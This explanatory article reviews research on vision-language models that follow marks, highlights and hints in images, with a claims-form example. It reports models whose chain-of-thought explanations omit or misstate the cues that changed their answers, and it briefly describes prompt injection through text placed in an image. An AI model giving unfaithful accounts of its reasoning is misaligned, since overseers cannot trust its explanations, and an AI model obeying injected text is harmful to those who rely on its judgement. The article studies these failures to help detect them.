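# Can vision-language models be trusted when the image already suggests an answer?

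## Marks, hints and other cues in the images a model is asked to judge

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) lists document reading, medical image analysis and computer control among the uses of such models. In all of these uses, the image often contains more than the thing the model has to judge, such as arrows on scans, ticks on forms and preselected boxes on web pages. A visual cue is anything visible in an image that points to an answer.

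Suppose an insurer sends scanned claims forms to a VLM for a second opinion, and the previous handler has already ticked "approve" on one of them. The model receives the form, the repair bill and the photographs of the damage, and also answers "approve". The value of that agreement depends on how the model reached its answer.

As an invented example, suppose the handler has ticked "approve" on 100 claims, 90 of which are sound. A model that ignores the tick and is right 80% of the time, on sound and unsound claims alike, approves 72 of the 90 sound claims and 2 of the 10 unsound ones. When it agrees with the handler, the claim is therefore sound 72 times out of 74, or about 97%. A model that copies the tick approves all 100, so its agreement leaves the chance of a sound claim at 90%, and it catches none of the handler's ten mistakes. An ordinary accuracy score would still rank the copying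 model higher, at 90% against 80%, even though it is useless as a second opinion.

### How a tick reaches the language model

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text that the model converts into lists of numbers (vectors). A VLM does something similar with pictures. Shapourian and colleagues describe the steps for ZAYA1-VL-8B, a small open model that follows a design common to many current VLMs:

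1. Software resizes the image and cuts it into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels.
2. A vision encoder, a neural network that has already learned from images, turns each patch into a vector.
3. A small connecting network merges each block of two by two patches into one vector and converts it to the format of the model's text tokens. The result is a visual token.
4. The language model takes in the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

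Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then merges them into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token corresponds to a square 56 pixels wide, so a small tick will usually share its square with the paper and print around it.

After that the picture gets no special treatment. In Qwen 2.5 VL, an open model from Alibaba, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. *CWCD* (2026), a work on the automatic writing of medical reports, calls them "visual words". If v stands for the visual tokens, x for the tokens of the question and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the model computes

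P(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₁ | v, x) × P(y₂ | v, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The tick and the dented door are both in v, and the formula doesn't distinguish the door as evidence from the tick as a colleague's opinion. If the model treats them differently, it learned to do so in training. The tick can also shape the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because those words are also y tokens produced from the same v.

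The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also adds visual features directly to the first three layers of the language model, and some experimental models have no separate image encoder. All of these models still process the tick together with the rest of the image.

There is causal evidence that words in an image enter the language model's internal state and affect its output from there. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) took photographs containing signs, labels and screens and made copies with the text painted out. They ran both versions through five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and compared the models' internal activity. Much of the difference lay along a few directions (in one model a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variance). Deleting those directions while the model ran cut text-reading accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B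 by up to 69.6 points.

With the text signal removed, Qwen3-VL-4B counted objects more accurately (95.7%, up from 91.4%). Steinberg and Gal suspect that reading competes with other visual processing for capacity. But InternVL3.5-4B got worse at every task, with counting accuracy falling from 78.9% to 69.2%. How separable text is from the rest of the scene therefore varies among small models, and five of them are too few to predict what would happen in a much larger system.

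### Four kinds of cue, three origins

Ticks, captions and rulers reach the model by the same route but do different work. The claims form can carry all four kinds.

| Kind of cue | On the claims form | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A ruler in the photograph, beside a 14 cm scratch | A fact about the damage |
| Pointer | A circle around the scratch | A place to look |
| Endorsement | The tick beside "approve" | A recommended answer, with no new fact about the damage |
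| Instruction | A printed line telling any reader to approve the claim | A command |

These kinds of cue overlap a little. A circle around a scratch also suggests that somebody thought the scratch mattered. An endorsement adds no information about the damage, but following it can still be reasonable if the person who made it is usually right. Endorsements are the easiest kind to study in isolation, because a researcher can mark one option of a multiple-choice question in advance and see whether the model's answers change.

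The origin of a cue also matters, mostly because it determines how often the cue is right. Cues from ordinary work, such as a handler's tick or a radiologist's arrow, are right about as often as the people who made them. A model that follows them will look accurate until one of those people makes a mistake. A formatting accident, such as a scanner setting that darkens the first box on every form, has no connection with the correct answer. A cue added to manipulate the model is worse than random, because whoever adds it wants a particular answer and has most reason to add it where the honest answer would be different. One form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which a third party places text in the model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. Researchers have tried this on clinical images, among others. The image may not show where a cue came from, since a claimant's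 tick can look exactly like a handler's.

The style of the markers drawn on an image can affect how accurately a model answers questions about it. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models on questions about marked points in photographs, such as which of two points is closer to the camera. They kept the photographs and questions the same but used 16 marker styles, which differed in size, shape, colour and label placement. Accuracy on the same items changed by as much as 21%. Llama 4 Scout judged depth more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red, but less accurately when they were blue. No style was best for every model, so the differences can't be explained only by some markers being easier to see.

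This result shows a more basic sensitivity to how a marker looks than cue following, which means choosing the wrong answer that a cue points to. These markers did not favour either answer. Newer models have since replaced the nine tested, and their rankings no longer matter much, but anyone who tests a model with a single style of marker should expect that style to account for part of the result.

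### Why models respond to marks

Models could use marks drawn on an image before anyone deliberately built that ability into them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture matches a caption. It writes no text, so it is a VLM only in an older, looser sense, but later VLMs have used its vision encoder. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found that drawing on an image could steer CLIP. They made copies of bird photographs, each with a red circle at a different candidate spot, and used CLIP to score which copy best fitted the name of a body part. This matched 58.2% of names to the right spot, compared with 25.5% for the standard method of cropping the image around each spot and 8.2% for random guessing. The circle probably worked better than cropping because it leaves the surroundings in view.

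They think CLIP learned to respond to red circles from the internet, where people circle things in red. To check, they filtered about 6 million images from part of CLIP's training data with an automatic classifier, looked through the 10,000 most likely to contain drawn marks, and found 70 that did. That is roughly 0.001%, though the classifier may have missed some. Only the larger versions of CLIP responded to the circle reliably, so it seems that a big enough model can learn a convention from very few examples.

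A model can also learn what a mark is associated with. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP sort synthetic faces under criminal labels such as "criminal" and "thief", neutral labels such as "person", and positive ones. They then added a red circle, which they used elsewhere only to point to part of an image. In one large version of CLIP, the share of faces put under the criminal labels rose from 63.9% to 80.9%. The share also rose in three of the other four versions they tested, but fell from 52.9% to 47.7% in the fifth. The researchers suspect that CLIP had learned the association from police footage and missing-person notices.

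Later in 2023, Yang, Zhang and colleagues used marks to help a model identify parts of an image, in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*. Their method uses separate software to divide an image into regions, prints a number on each region, and then gives the model the image and the question. GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, could then answer "number 9" instead of giving coordinates. On a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, its score rose from 25.7 to 86.4.

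That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the marks, because the other software had already outlined the candidates and GPT-4V had only to choose among them. The sample was also small, at 177 objects in 100 images. But the gain is large, and it shows why developers want models that give weight to marks. Yang and colleagues didn't know the reason for it, but guessed that the training data may have included labelled charts and figures. Two open models of the day could hardly interpret the numbers at all. Marks could also mislead GPT-4V. In one picture, the number for a backpack sat on the upper body of the person wearing it, and GPT-4V gave that number when asked for the person.

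Developers have since deliberately trained models in this skill. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists 30 million samples for reading text in images, about 30 million synthetic samples in other languages, and 3 million PDF files from the web, along with training in locating objects. Without this training, a model would be useless on a claims form because it could not tell which boxes the claimant had filled in. Models that rely too much on marks therefore can't be fixed by making them unable to see marks at all.

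### When following a cue is a mistake

Some errors look like cue following but come from memory. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five models to count. The models scored 100% on unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% on the altered ones, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar answer that the researchers had written down beforehand. The shoe had no "three" marked on it, so a model that answered "three" was not following a mark. Researchers can separate the two faults by asking the same question about the same image without the cue, which is the clean condition. An error caused by a tick should then disappear, but one caused by memory will stay.

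Following a mark in an image more closely resembles sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what a user seems to want or believe even when that makes its answers less accurate. But on the claims form, the handler made the tick. The handler may not be the user, and the user may have no opinion on the claim. A model might follow the tick to please the user, or because ticks in its training data were mostly correct. It would answer "approve" in both cases, so the answer alone can't distinguish the motives, if "motive" is the right word.

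An outsider can judge whether the answer depends on the cue and whether the task allows that. A judgement is independent of a cue if the judge reaches it from the evidence in the case and would have reached it even if the cue were missing or pointed the other way. Following a cue is a fault when the task calls for an independent judgement, but it may be right when the cue is reliable evidence for the question.

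Whether a model should use the tick depends on what the insurer wants to know. If the insurer asks which box the handler ticked, the tick is the answer. If the insurer wants the best overall estimate of whether the claim is sound, the model should give the tick some weight, in proportion to the handler's track record, which the form does not show. If the insurer wants a second opinion, the model should give the tick no weight, however good the handler is, because the second opinion is meant to find the claims the handler got wrong.

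## Multiple-choice questions with one answer already marked

An exam question with one bubble already filled in is one of the simplest ways for an image to suggest an answer. Because the correct answer is known, researchers can measure how often a model picks the marked option and how much accuracy it loses as a result. *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models* (Lim and Lee, 2024) seems to be the first study to test VLMs this way. It used Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the open model LLaVA 1.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages are not a guide to current products. The design is still useful, as is a finding about formats that affects how researchers should test newer models.

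### How the experiment worked

Lim and Lee took questions from two existing benchmarks. MMLU tests factual knowledge and calculation, with four options per question. Social IQa asks what would be appropriate or likely in an everyday social situation, with three options. They turned each question into a picture of a page, with the question at the top and the options beneath it. This neutral picture was the clean condition. They then made further copies of the same question, each with a different option marked, in one of four styles:

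- a filled bubble and coloured text (MMLU)
- text at twice the normal font size, with no filled bubble and no highlight (MMLU)
- a filled bubble and a yellow highlight (Social IQa)
- a light-blue highlight on a page that looks like an ordinary website (Social IQa)

For each condition, they recorded the score (the percentage of questions the model got right) and the share of answers that went to each option. If a mark has no influence, the share for C should be about the same whether or not C is marked.

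For GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA they also looked at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" before it answered. For an answer letter k and a marked option m, they computed the average change over all N questions:

Δ(k, m) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [P(k | question i with m marked) − P(k | question i unmarked)]

This measure can detect an influence too weak to change the answer. Suppose a mark on C raises the probability of "C" from 10% to 35% and lowers that of "A" from 80% to 55%. The model still answers "A", so the answer shares don't change. Such shifts occur in newer systems. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers without writing out any reasoning. Changing how a task was presented or adding text to it moved the answer probabilities by about 3 to 9 points on average, even where the decision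 stayed the same.

### What the marks did on MMLU

The first four rows of the table give the percentage of answers that went to an option, first with nothing marked and then with that option's bubble filled and its text coloured.

| | Claude Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 → 18 | 17.2 → 47.2 | 19.0 → 32.5 | 27.2 → 27.0 |
| B | 24 → 30 | 18.6 → 55.1 | 34.6 → 45.7 | 27.0 → 27.0 |
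| C | 25 → 45 | 27.8 → 72.7 | 28.8 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 22.8 |
| D | 28 → 49 | 36.5 → 72.7 | 17.7 → 41.3 | 21.3 → 22.4 |
| Score, nothing marked | 64 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 50.2 |
| Lowest score with a mark | 57 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 48.3 |

The mark affected Gemini 1.5 Flash the most. The model chose C on 27.75% of questions when nothing was marked and on 72.73% when C was marked, and its score fell from 73.02% to 49.84%. So at least 23% of its answers went from right to wrong. The share is higher if the mark also corrected some of its mistakes, which it may well have done, since C was the right answer to some questions.

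The marks affected GPT-4o-mini less. When D was marked, its share of D answers more than doubled, yet its score rose slightly, from 72.08% to 73.62%. Without marks, it had chosen D on only 17.71% of questions. If the right answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters, it had been missing many questions where D was correct, and the mark would have helped it get some of them right. Marking any of the other three options lowered its score by 5 to 9 points.

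Lim and Lee describe Claude Haiku as resilient on this test, which seems generous. Its score never fell by more than 7 points, and marking A or B raised the share of answers choosing that option by only 4 and 6 points, but marking C or D raised it by 20 and 21 points. For GPT-4o-mini, which they rate as more susceptible, marking C raised the share by only about 14 points.

The position of the mark mattered for Gemini too. When A was marked, a net 36% of the answers that had previously gone to other options switched to A, while marking C switched a net 62% to C. A test that always marked A would have made Gemini look much less susceptible than it was.

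The share of LLaVA's answers going to each option did not change significantly. LLaVA may have ignored the marks, or it may never have connected a filled bubble with the option beside it. Its token probabilities don't clearly support either explanation. The probability of "D" rose most whichever option was marked (tied with "C" when A was marked), so the marks apparently affected LLaVA's output without shifting it towards the marked option. A model may pass this kind of test only because it can't read the form properly. Asking it which option is marked would help rule this out before concluding that it resists the suggestion.

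Shares can also stay steady while individual answers change in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues reordered the answer options, Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, changed 24.19% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only 0.21%. Lim and Lee say their method includes counting changed answers, but they report only shares and scores in their tables.

### Two highlights, two different rankings

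The Social IQa results are the most useful part of the study because three of the models were tested on the same kind of question with two marking styles. This table shows how much an option's share of the answers rose when it was marked, in percentage points, averaged over all the options.

| Model | MMLU, bubble and coloured text | Social IQa, web style | Social IQa, bubble and yellow highlight |
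|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12.8 | 9.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.9 | 31.9 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5 | 9.2 | 11.4 |

Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini are practically indistinguishable in the web style, but with the yellow highlight, Claude Haiku is by far the most susceptible of the three models. When C was marked in yellow, it chose C on every question, and its score fell from 76% to 44%, which is the share of questions where C was the right answer.

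A model's susceptibility to a marked answer therefore depends on the format of the mark as well as the model. An evaluator who had tried only the web style would have passed Claude Haiku, and an insurer relying on that evaluation might then have given it forms marked with a yellow highlighter. A good result in one format doesn't show that a model is reliable in others, though a bad result is enough to show that it has a problem.

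It is less clear which difference between the two formats mattered. Claude Haiku scored 75% and 76% on the unmarked versions, so it could evidently read both. But the yellow style also had a filled bubble, and the web style changed the look of the whole page. The bubble, the colour, or the two together could explain the gap.

Later work on the appearance of text makes this dependence on format less surprising. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) took 100 short sentences that each contained both positive and negative words and rendered them as images. They asked four older open models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative, and scored the answers +1, 0 and −1. Colouring positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by up to 0.42, and colouring negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48, while the scores of two versions of LLaVA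 hardly changed.

Ide and colleagues also tested contrast instead of colour. They showed the models a passage with a question, printed one wrong word in solid black, and made the rest of the text progressively paler. Qwen2-VL-7B had reacted most to colour but included the black word in only 4% to 6% of its answers, so a model's sensitivity to colour evidently doesn't predict its sensitivity to contrast. For IDEFICS2-8B, the figure rose from 24% to 36% as the other text faded, but this model could barely answer the questions, so its errors are weaker evidence about how it weighs what it has read.

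Models may also fail to notice some marking styles. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) found that most of the VLMs it tested named the colour of printed text almost perfectly, with Gemini 3 Flash at 100%. The best model identified the font style, such as bold or italic, only 33.6% of the time, and the most common mistake was to call everything regular. A test that marked the endorsed option in bold could therefore find that models rarely follow the cue only because they did not notice it. The effect of a style also varies with the task. When Feng and colleagues varied markers that favoured no answer in depth questions, marker size and label position generally affected accuracy more than colour or shape.

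### Is "sycophancy" the right word?

Lim and Lee first called the effect "visual sycophancy". They later renamed it "agreeableness bias", and also "multi-modal agreeableness", which they define as a tendency to choose the option that shows the user's intent or emphasis. Intent and emphasis suggest different causes, and at least three explanations fit the main results. The model may be deferring to the user, the mark may be drawing its attention to one option, or the model may reasonably be taking a filled bubble to mark the correct answer.

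A model defers to a user only if it treats the mark as the user's opinion. The model wasn't told who had made the mark in any of the four styles, so the experiment can't show whether its answer would have changed if the mark had been someone else's. Li and colleagues did vary the source, but they used written statements instead of marks. They added a wrong conclusion to a task and measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. Across the decision models, this share was 13.35% when the statement credited the conclusion to a previous system, 17.16% when it was a user's opinion, 20.89% when the user put it strongly, and 29.14% when it came from a tool.

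If a tendency to please the user were the main cause, the user's opinion should have had the most influence, but it did not. Correct conclusions from a tool also fixed the most wrong answers, which looks more like reliance on a source that is usually accurate. However, the influence grew with stronger wording, which fits deference. These models are also built to make quick choices, so a conversational assistant might behave differently.

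The doubled font size is the control most relevant to attention. People don't normally select an answer by enlarging it, and large print is weak evidence of what a user thinks. For GPT-4o-mini, doubling the font size of an option still raised the probability of that option's letter more than any other. Prominence alone therefore seems enough to cause some effect, and explaining it doesn't require deference to the user or an answer key.

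This evidence is thin, however. Lim and Lee report the font-size result only as a plot of token probabilities for one model, with no answer shares or scores, so it is unclear how often the larger text changed an answer. Larger text is also easier to read. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which presents benchmark questions as images, found that font size alone changed the scores of much newer models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on MMLU, even though no option was larger than the others. Part of the font-size effect in GPT-4o-mini could therefore come from the model reading the larger option better than the rest.

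The answer-key explanation is the most favorable to the models. On a real worksheet, a filled bubble means that somebody chose that answer, and a yellow highlight often means that somebody wanted to draw attention to it. A model trained on many completed worksheets could reasonably have learned that the marked option is usually right. Claude Haiku's 100% under the yellow highlight looks a lot like the result of treating the highlight as an answer key. Its much weaker response to the web style would also fit, since a highlighted option on a website may only be the current selection.

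But yellow is also more vivid than light blue, so the attention explanation accounts for the difference equally well. And Claude Haiku chose A only 66% of the time when A was marked in yellow, which is hard to explain if the model was simply copying an answer key. A useful control would be to cross out an option in bright red. The mark would be at least as conspicuous as a highlight but would indicate that the option is wrong, so a model that interprets the mark's meaning should choose that option less often.

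There is also no human comparison. *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows why one would help. It studied language models that grade written answers and prefer those with headings and bullet points, and it showed 30 of the same answer pairs to human readers. Four of the five models preferred this formatting much more than the readers did, which the paper counts as bias, while GPT-4o's preference appeared to match the readers'. If people given a pre-marked exam page also tended to choose the marked option, "sycophancy" would be an odd name for the same behaviour in a model. The model's answers would still be useless as a second opinion, so a human baseline would help settle what to call the behaviour more than how much practical risk it poses.

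"Agreeableness" is not obviously better, because it suggests a general inclination to agree, which text models don't reliably have. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this inclination and found that models leaned towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

The original name is still used to some extent. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) cites Lim and Lee's experiment as evidence that VLMs favour pre-marked or prominent answers. But other researchers use similar terms for different things. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) use "visual sycophancy" for cases where a model registers that an image is blank but still makes up an answer about it. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues use "sycophantic modality gap" for their finding that sycophancy is much more pronounced when a model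 processes images than when it processes only text. Rates of "visual sycophancy" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking what each paper counted. "Cue following" is a safer term for the behaviour with marked options because it makes no claim about the cause.

### Gaps in the published numbers

Lim and Lee do not say how many questions each model answered, but the percentages give some indication. Claude Haiku's are all whole numbers, which fits a sample of about 100, while GPT-4o-mini's MMLU figures fit about 960 questions and LLaVA's fit 1,000. With 100 questions, Claude Haiku's rises of 4 and 6 points on MMLU could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain its rises of 20 points or more. GPT-4o-mini's Social IQa figures fit about 300 questions in the web style and 1,000 in the yellow style, so the small difference between its results in the two styles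 may come partly from different questions.

Claude Haiku's answer shares on MMLU also add up to only 90% to 95%. The remainder may be refusals or answers that the software could not interpret, but the paper doesn't explain it. This affects the results slightly. When A was marked, its share rose by 4 points and the combined share of B, C and D did not fall, so the extra As came, on balance, from questions that previously had no recorded answer. The table also has a small error in LLaVA's row for D, where it prints a change of −1.10 although the share rose by 1.1.

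The abstract creates a more serious ambiguity by saying that the marks were added to questions the models had initially answered correctly. If the tables covered only those questions, every unmarked score would be 100%, but the scores run from about 50% to 87%. The tables must therefore include questions the models initially got wrong. They also combine results for marks on right answers with results for marks on wrong ones, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy gap between the two (the first minus the second). Nor can they determine the rate of cue following, except in extreme cases such as Claude Haiku's 100%.

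Nobody appears to have repeated the pre-marked MMLU test on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest later experiment, *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) used marks in the image to suggest wrong answers and found large differences between newer open models and between tasks.

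## Hints and thickened boxes on photographs, and the explanations that omit them

A model's answer doesn't show whether a mark influenced it, but many VLMs also write out an explanation. If explanations reliably contained sentences like "I chose 'approve' because that box is already ticked", an insurer could catch cue following by reading them. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) measured how often explanations acknowledge such cues. The researchers added cues to photographs and to the questions about them, found the cases where a cue had changed the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue. They count an explanation as faithful only if it gives the cue as a reason for the answer.

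### Six cues on the same questions

The base set was 100 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual perception. Each photograph has a red box around one object and a blue box around another, and the task is to pick the object closer to the camera. The researchers chose these questions because they require looking at the picture, are fairly hard for VLMs, and use boxes that are easy to alter. The correct answers were balanced between options A and B, and between the left and right sides of the picture.

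Each of the three text cues has a rough counterpart in the image:

| Cue in the text | Counterpart in the image |
|---|---|
| A written hint, such as "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint printed over the photograph |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

None of the six cues is evidence about which object is nearer. Hints, asterisks and thick boxes single out an answer, whereas order and position matter only if a model tends to prefer, say, the first option or the object on the left.

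The researchers tested 12 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Six were ordinary versions of Llama, Qwen and InternVL. The paper describes two more, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, as fine-tuned on examples of written-out reasoning. It classes the other four (QVQ-72B, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as trained with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes its own reasoning and gets a reward when the final answer is correct.

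### The accuracy gap

Lim and Lee's tables combined marks on right answers with marks on wrong ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues kept them apart by asking each question twice, once with the cue favouring the right answer and once with it favouring the wrong one. The accuracy gap is the difference:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer − accuracy when it favours the wrong answer

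Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right when the hint is correct and 55 right when the hint is wrong, an accuracy gap of 30 points. The model might be right both times on 52 questions, wrong both times on 12, right only with the correct hint on 33, and right only with the wrong hint on 3. The gap is the difference between the last two counts.

An explanation ought to mention the hint on those 33 questions, because the answer moved with it. A few of those changes are probably due to chance, since three answers moved the other way. The gap doesn't show how much the correct hint helped and how much the wrong hint hurt. If the same model scored 80 in the clean condition, the correct hint gained it 5 answers and the wrong hint lost it 25. If it scored 60, the correct hint gained it 25 and the wrong hint lost it 5.

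Many models relied on the cue enough to produce large gaps even when they saw no examples that encouraged it. Earlier studies had often used such examples to create a bias, and critics called the set-up artificial. The researchers also tried showing a model 25 solved examples first, sometimes with the cue pointing to the right answer in every one. This widened the gaps of the models trained by reinforcement learning but made no statistically detectable difference to the others.

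### Relied on, discarded or unmentioned

The researchers had GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, sort the explanations into three classes:

- **Relied on:** the explanation gives the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer.
- **Discarded:** the explanation mentions the cue but implies that the answer would have been the same without it.
- **Unmentioned:** the cue does not appear.

If the answer changed with the cue, only a "relied on" explanation counts as faithful. A "discarded" explanation is then arguably worse than one that doesn't mention the cue, because the change in answer shows that the cue had an influence.

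There are practical reasons to use a model for this. Twelve models, six cues and two versions of 100 questions could produce 14,400 explanations, even before the tests with solved examples. A keyword search could process them but couldn't distinguish "the hint says A, so A" from "the hint says A, but the picture shows B". It would also find "box" in many explanations that don't mention thickness, because the question itself mentions the boxes.

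A model can also sort explanations badly, and Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4.1 agreed with human readers. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, checked their sorter, a smaller OpenAI model that looked for mentions of hints in the explanations of text-only models. It agreed with their labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 16 explanations in 100 mentioned the hint, and the sorter found 5 of them, missed 11 and wrongly flagged 9 others. Overall agreement was high because most explanations didn't mention the hint. GPT-4.1 may well do better, but a low rate of acknowledgment is hard to interpret without this kind of check.

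### Which cues the explanations mention

Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the cues much more often than the rest and also had smaller accuracy gaps. The other models almost never mentioned them, however large the gap. The two models in the fine-tuned group did no better than the ordinary ones, so training a model to produce long explanations is evidently not enough to get it to mention the cues.

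Even the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned image cues less often than text cues. Explanations mentioned hints more often than asterisks or thick boxes, and did not mention box thickness or left-right position with any significant frequency. So when a thicker box changed a model's answer, the explanation usually omitted it. The paper shows these rates only as plots, and many are based on few explanations. If a cue changes 15 answers and no explanation mentions it, the true rate of mention could still be nearly 20%.

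These models named cues more often when the cue favoured the wrong answer, which is when a reader most needs to know about it. But seeing 25 examples in which the cue always revealed the answer didn't make them name it more often. Nor does naming a cue show that a model resisted it, since Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that a model can name cues more often and also follow them more often.

The advantage of reinforcement learning is less certain than the size of the difference suggests, because the researchers compared existing products that differ in much besides their training. The grouping is also questionable, because VLM-R1's developers describe it as "R1-style", after a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning. If VLM-R1 belongs with the reinforcement-learning models, at least one of them almost never named the cues. On the other hand, OpenAI provides only a summary of o4-mini's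 reasoning, and the Gemini models wrote out theirs in their answers at the researchers' request. Some mentions of the cues may have been lost, so the true rates for these models could be higher.

### Explanations that switch at the end

Some explanations contradicted the model's answer without mentioning the cue. One described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues call it inconsistent reasoning when the explanation supports the right answer but the model then gives the other one. Sometimes the explanation does mention the cue where it switches answers, as when a model wrote that the hint made no spatial sense but followed it because it had been "instructed" to.

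Inconsistent explanations were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, including among answers that did not change between the two versions. They could therefore serve as a warning sign. A reader who doesn't know what cue to look for can still notice that the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning, and software could send such cases to a person.

The researchers haven't tested an alarm based on inconsistency in a working system, and false alarms seem likely. Their definition of an inconsistency includes simply writing the wrong option letter, and models also contradict themselves when no cue is present. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of photographs and asked separately whether the two were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. These contradictions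 are between two replies instead of within one, but they suggest that such an alarm would partly detect difficult images.

Inconsistent reasoning was also rarer for image cues, the cues that explanations most often omit. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possibility is that a written hint conflicts with the model's description of the scene, so that both can appear in the same explanation. A thicker box may instead change the description itself. If the model describes the boxed object as nearer from the first sentence, the explanation contains no correct reasoning for the final answer to contradict.

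### Birds, hair colour and "reasonableness"

The researchers also looked at cues already in the images. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background may agree with the answer (a water bird on water) or conflict with it. In CelebA, the model has to say whether a celebrity has blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in that dataset, so gender conflicts with the answer for blond men and for women who aren't blond. The table gives accuracy in percent, first where the cue agrees with the right answer and then where it conflicts.

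| Model | Waterbirds accuracy | Explanations that rely on the background | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72 → 54 | 81% | 91 → 89 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 98 → 85 | 72% | 92 → 90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93 → 34 | 67% | 91 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 → 64 | 76% | 91 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98 → 75 | 88% | 92 → 82 |
| Llama 3.2V-11B | 97 → 49 | 41% | 94 → 88 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95 → 36 | 94% | 94 → 87 |
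| VLM-R1 | 93 → 29 | 83% | 85 → 89 |
| QVQ-72B | 96 → 62 | 88% | 93 → 85 |
| o4-mini | 96 → 85 | 87% | 93 → 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 → 86 | 81% | 81 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 90 | 70% | 92 → 87 |

On Waterbirds, every model often gave the background as a reason. On CelebA, QVQ-72B gave gender as a reason 1% of the time and the other models never did, although many explanations mentioned the person's gender in passing.

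Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that the "reasonableness" of a cue explains the difference. It makes sense to cite habitat when identifying a bird, or a hint when choosing an answer. But gender is a poor reason for calling hair blond, and the thickness of a box is a poor reason for calling an object near, so the explanations leave them out even when they affect the answer. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers say they have no theory of why models name some cues more than others.

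The Waterbirds figures support the idea that the kind of cue matters. The eight models that almost never named a cue on CV-Bench gave the background as a reason in 75% of explanations on average, close to the 82% for the four trained by reinforcement learning. These eight can evidently name an influence when it is one that people usually mention. Models learn to write explanations largely from human ones, and people cite habitat to explain a bird's identity but rarely cite the thickness of an outline to explain distance. Imitation could therefore produce the same pattern without the models judging what is reasonable.

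The CelebA results are weaker support because most of the accuracy gaps are small, and VLM-R1's is in the opposite direction. The two groups also contain different people, so blond men may be harder to classify, perhaps because their hair tends to be darker. Where gender had little effect on the answers, an explanation that omits it is accurate.

The models may also be unable to report some visual cues. *Reading ≠ Seeing* found that VLMs were poor at identifying bold and italic print, and box thickness may be similarly hard for them to identify. Asking each model which box was thicker would help distinguish a failure to notice the cue from a failure to mention it.

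### Can a reader tell what the model relied on?

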